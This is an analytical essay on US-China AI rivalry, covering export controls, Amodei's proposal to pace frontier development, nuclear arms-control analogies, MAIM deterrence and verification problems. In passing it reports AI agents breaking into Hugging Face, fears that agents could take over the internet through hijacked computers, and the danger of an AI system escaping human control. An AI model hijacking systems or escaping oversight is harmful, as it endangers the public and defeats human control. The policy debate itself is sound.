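In 2019 two former Obama administration officials, Kurt Campbell and Jake Sullivan, proposed a new China policy in *Competition Without Catastrophe*, an article in Foreign Affairs. They thought earlier governments had been wrong to expect trade and contact to change China's political system, and they warned against expecting American pressure to make it give way or collapse. They wanted to treat competition as a lasting condition and to seek coexistence on terms that favoured American interests and values.

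Kennan had justified containment by predicting that the Soviet system would decline if Americans were patient. Campbell and Sullivan could not promise the same of China, so they asked Americans to accept a rivalry with no end in sight. Their position is probably more realistic, but it is harder to sell to voters who want to know how the United States will win.

Both men joined the Biden administration in 2021. In September 2022 Sullivan, by then national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month the government restricted chip sales to China. The administration also held the Geneva talks on AI and obtained the promise in Lima about nuclear weapons. Its officials saw both the controls and the talks as part of managing the competition.

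Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attacked this policy in Foreign Affairs in 2024. They compared it to the détente of the 1970s and argued that America had to win the competition rather than manage it. Like Senator Jackson, they thought the rival government was dangerous abroad partly because of how it ruled at home.

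Although Trump tells Americans they are winning the AI competition with China, in practice he manages it, and he has continued much of what Biden's officials did. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he has kept export controls on the most advanced chips but been open to selling China somewhat less powerful ones. He also has to avoid provoking Beijing into restricting rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told NDTV that leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against every other dispute.

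### Slowing down without giving up the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, asked for much more than a dialogue. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, still training new ones but taking enough time to make them safe.

Two developments persuaded him. AI systems now help build their successors, and he fears they could improve faster than people's ability to understand and control them. The July break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He thinks more capable agents with similar faults might take over the internet within six to twelve months, through a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

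He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit independent evaluators, which Anthropic has promised to do whatever its competitors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

KPBS reports that Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", but also that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore wants Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. He expects these measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

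The two halves of the plan are compatible if American companies use part of their lead to slow down. Suppose they are 18 months ahead and spend 12 of those months on safety. They will still be six months ahead, and further ahead if chip controls have slowed China in the meantime. An American who fears China can accept that plan, but a Chinese official can do the same arithmetic and see it as confirming his suspicion of American safety talk.

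In Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The two aims are logically compatible, because companies in democratic countries could slow down together before China joined them. But the measures that protect the democracies' lead in the meantime make China less likely to join. Offering to sell China chips in return for restraint would at least give a government something to bargain with.

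Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, criticizes Amodei's language in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, because he thinks it unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He cites a study which found that people are less willing to cooperate with an adversary against a common threat after hearing that adversary described negatively. He would rather follow the example of SALT, the missile talks that Amodei himself mentions, and stress what both sides stand to lose. Harsh words may matter less than he thinks, since Reagan's "evil empire" speech did not prevent the INF Treaty. The chip controls are probably a greater obstacle to cooperation than Amodei's language.

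Amodei's authority comes from running a company that builds these systems, but that is also a reason to be wary of him, because his company competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher who once worked with him, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is. Sam Altman, the head of Amodei's American competitor OpenAI, nevertheless agreed with him about pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Trump disagreed, calling efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America.

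### Kissinger, Allison and the nuclear comparison

Some Americans defend cooperation by appealing to the Cold War. In October 2023, Kissinger, who had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs. They argued that Americans and Russians had learned to limit the nuclear danger while remaining enemies, and that Biden and Xi should begin talking about AI before the technology became more dangerous.

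They acknowledged that AI differs from nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, but private companies are building AI. Software is also harder for inspectors to count than missiles because it is easy to copy and hide. And AI changes so fast that negotiators may not have years to work out a treaty. These differences weaken the case for copying old treaties more than the case for talking, and if AI is moving quickly, there is more reason to start talks early.

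In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that the United States and China could restrain each other without an agreement. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each side would be able to attack the other's critical AI infrastructure (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). A government might then decide not to seek world domination through superintelligence, because it would expect its rival to sabotage the project.

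An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government has to strike before anyone has been hurt, because afterwards may be too late. It would need to know how close its rival was to superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. A government might strike too late, or bomb a data centre over a harmless project and start a war. The two countries would therefore need to talk about which projects would provoke an attack, so even MAIM would require some cooperation.

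Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison add to the differences that Kissinger and Allison acknowledged: AI has many civilian uses, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because researchers can learn from nuclear policies that failed or would not work for AI.

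One of those failures bears directly on Bessent's argument. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz discusses, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. Other causes, including secrecy and American domestic politics, also contributed to the Baruch Plan's failure. Still, America's nuclear lead was never greater than in 1946, and it did not produce an agreement.

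Jeffrey Ding, another scholar in Hatz's review, studied attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. He found that the more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because each risked revealing secrets. On this evidence, Bessent should find it easier to set up an alert channel than to share tests for advanced models.

### The case against cooperation

American opponents of AI cooperation have three main objections, and each has some force.

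Talks might give China time to catch up. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who now works for Anthropic, told senators that China has two of the three resources that matter for AI, energy and talent, and meaningfully lags only in chips, because it cannot yet make enough advanced ones at home. If he is right, China mainly needs time to build factories, and an agreement that slowed American companies would provide it. China has also been closing the gap in models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a measure on which the American advantage fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

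A dialogue does not slow anyone down, however, so this objection applies more to pacing than to what the two governments have agreed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules advocates actually want would affect the race by perhaps one or two percent, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) gives a smaller advantage, with 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. On either figure, the rules would reduce the American lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten also says that most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too.

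The objection about verification is harder to answer. A government could hide the training of an AI model much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. But Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, argues that inspectors could concentrate on the chips, which are physical objects, and that the remaining problems might then be no worse than those negotiators solved for nuclear weapons. Governments would have to develop the methods first, though. Until they do, an American president can defend exchanges of warnings much more easily than limits on training, because warnings are useful even if China conceals some things.

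The third objection is that America's lead in AI is itself the safeguard. Amodei and Pottinger wrote in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2025) that legislators of both parties recognised that America must lead in AI to preserve national security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI. Some advocates go further and expect the first country with superintelligence to be able to dominate all the others. If they are right, America would be safer getting there before China than relying on a promise from Beijing.

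One good reason to want a democracy to lead in AI is that China's government imprisons its critics and could use powerful AI to control people more completely. But a lead mainly protects Americans from what China might do with AI. It gives them little protection from accidents in their own laboratories, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why Americans should assume they would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant. He also asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Paul Triolo adds, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that believing the winner will take everything could itself bring the two countries closer to war, possibly over Taiwan.

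### If China caught up

The United States has far more computing power than China, but KPBS reports that by some measures Chinese models are already just as capable. It therefore matters which of these arguments an American official could still use if the United States lost its lead.

Bessent has said that there would be no talks if China led, so his argument from strength could not justify talks in that case. He may be wrong that talks would end. Moscow agreed to limit missiles in 1972, after roughly catching up with the United States, which had more reason to negotiate then than when it was far ahead. But an official who wanted to keep talking to China after it took the lead would need to give the public a new reason.

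If China caught up, Amodei's plan would lose the months of lead that were supposed to make a slowdown possible. American companies could no longer slow down alone without falling behind, and the government would find it much harder to let them. Amodei could still argue for a slowdown that included China, and Beijing might be more receptive, since a country that has caught up has less reason to suspect a trick. Verification would still be a problem, and it would matter more.

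The argument for managed competition would still hold, because Campbell and Sullivan did not base their case for coexistence on a prediction about who would win. But they wanted terms that favoured the United States, and those would be harder to get.

The argument from a common threat would be just as strong if China took the lead in AI. Criminals could still attack American banks, and an AI system that escaped human control would be as dangerous wherever it was built. Americans would have even more reason to want early warning from China, because the most powerful systems would be there. In November Bessent put more weight on these shared dangers than he had in June, but he has also repeatedly told Americans that China talks to them because America is ahead. Khrushchev created a similar difficulty by promising to overtake the United States by 1970, and his successors dealt with it by no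 longer mentioning the date.
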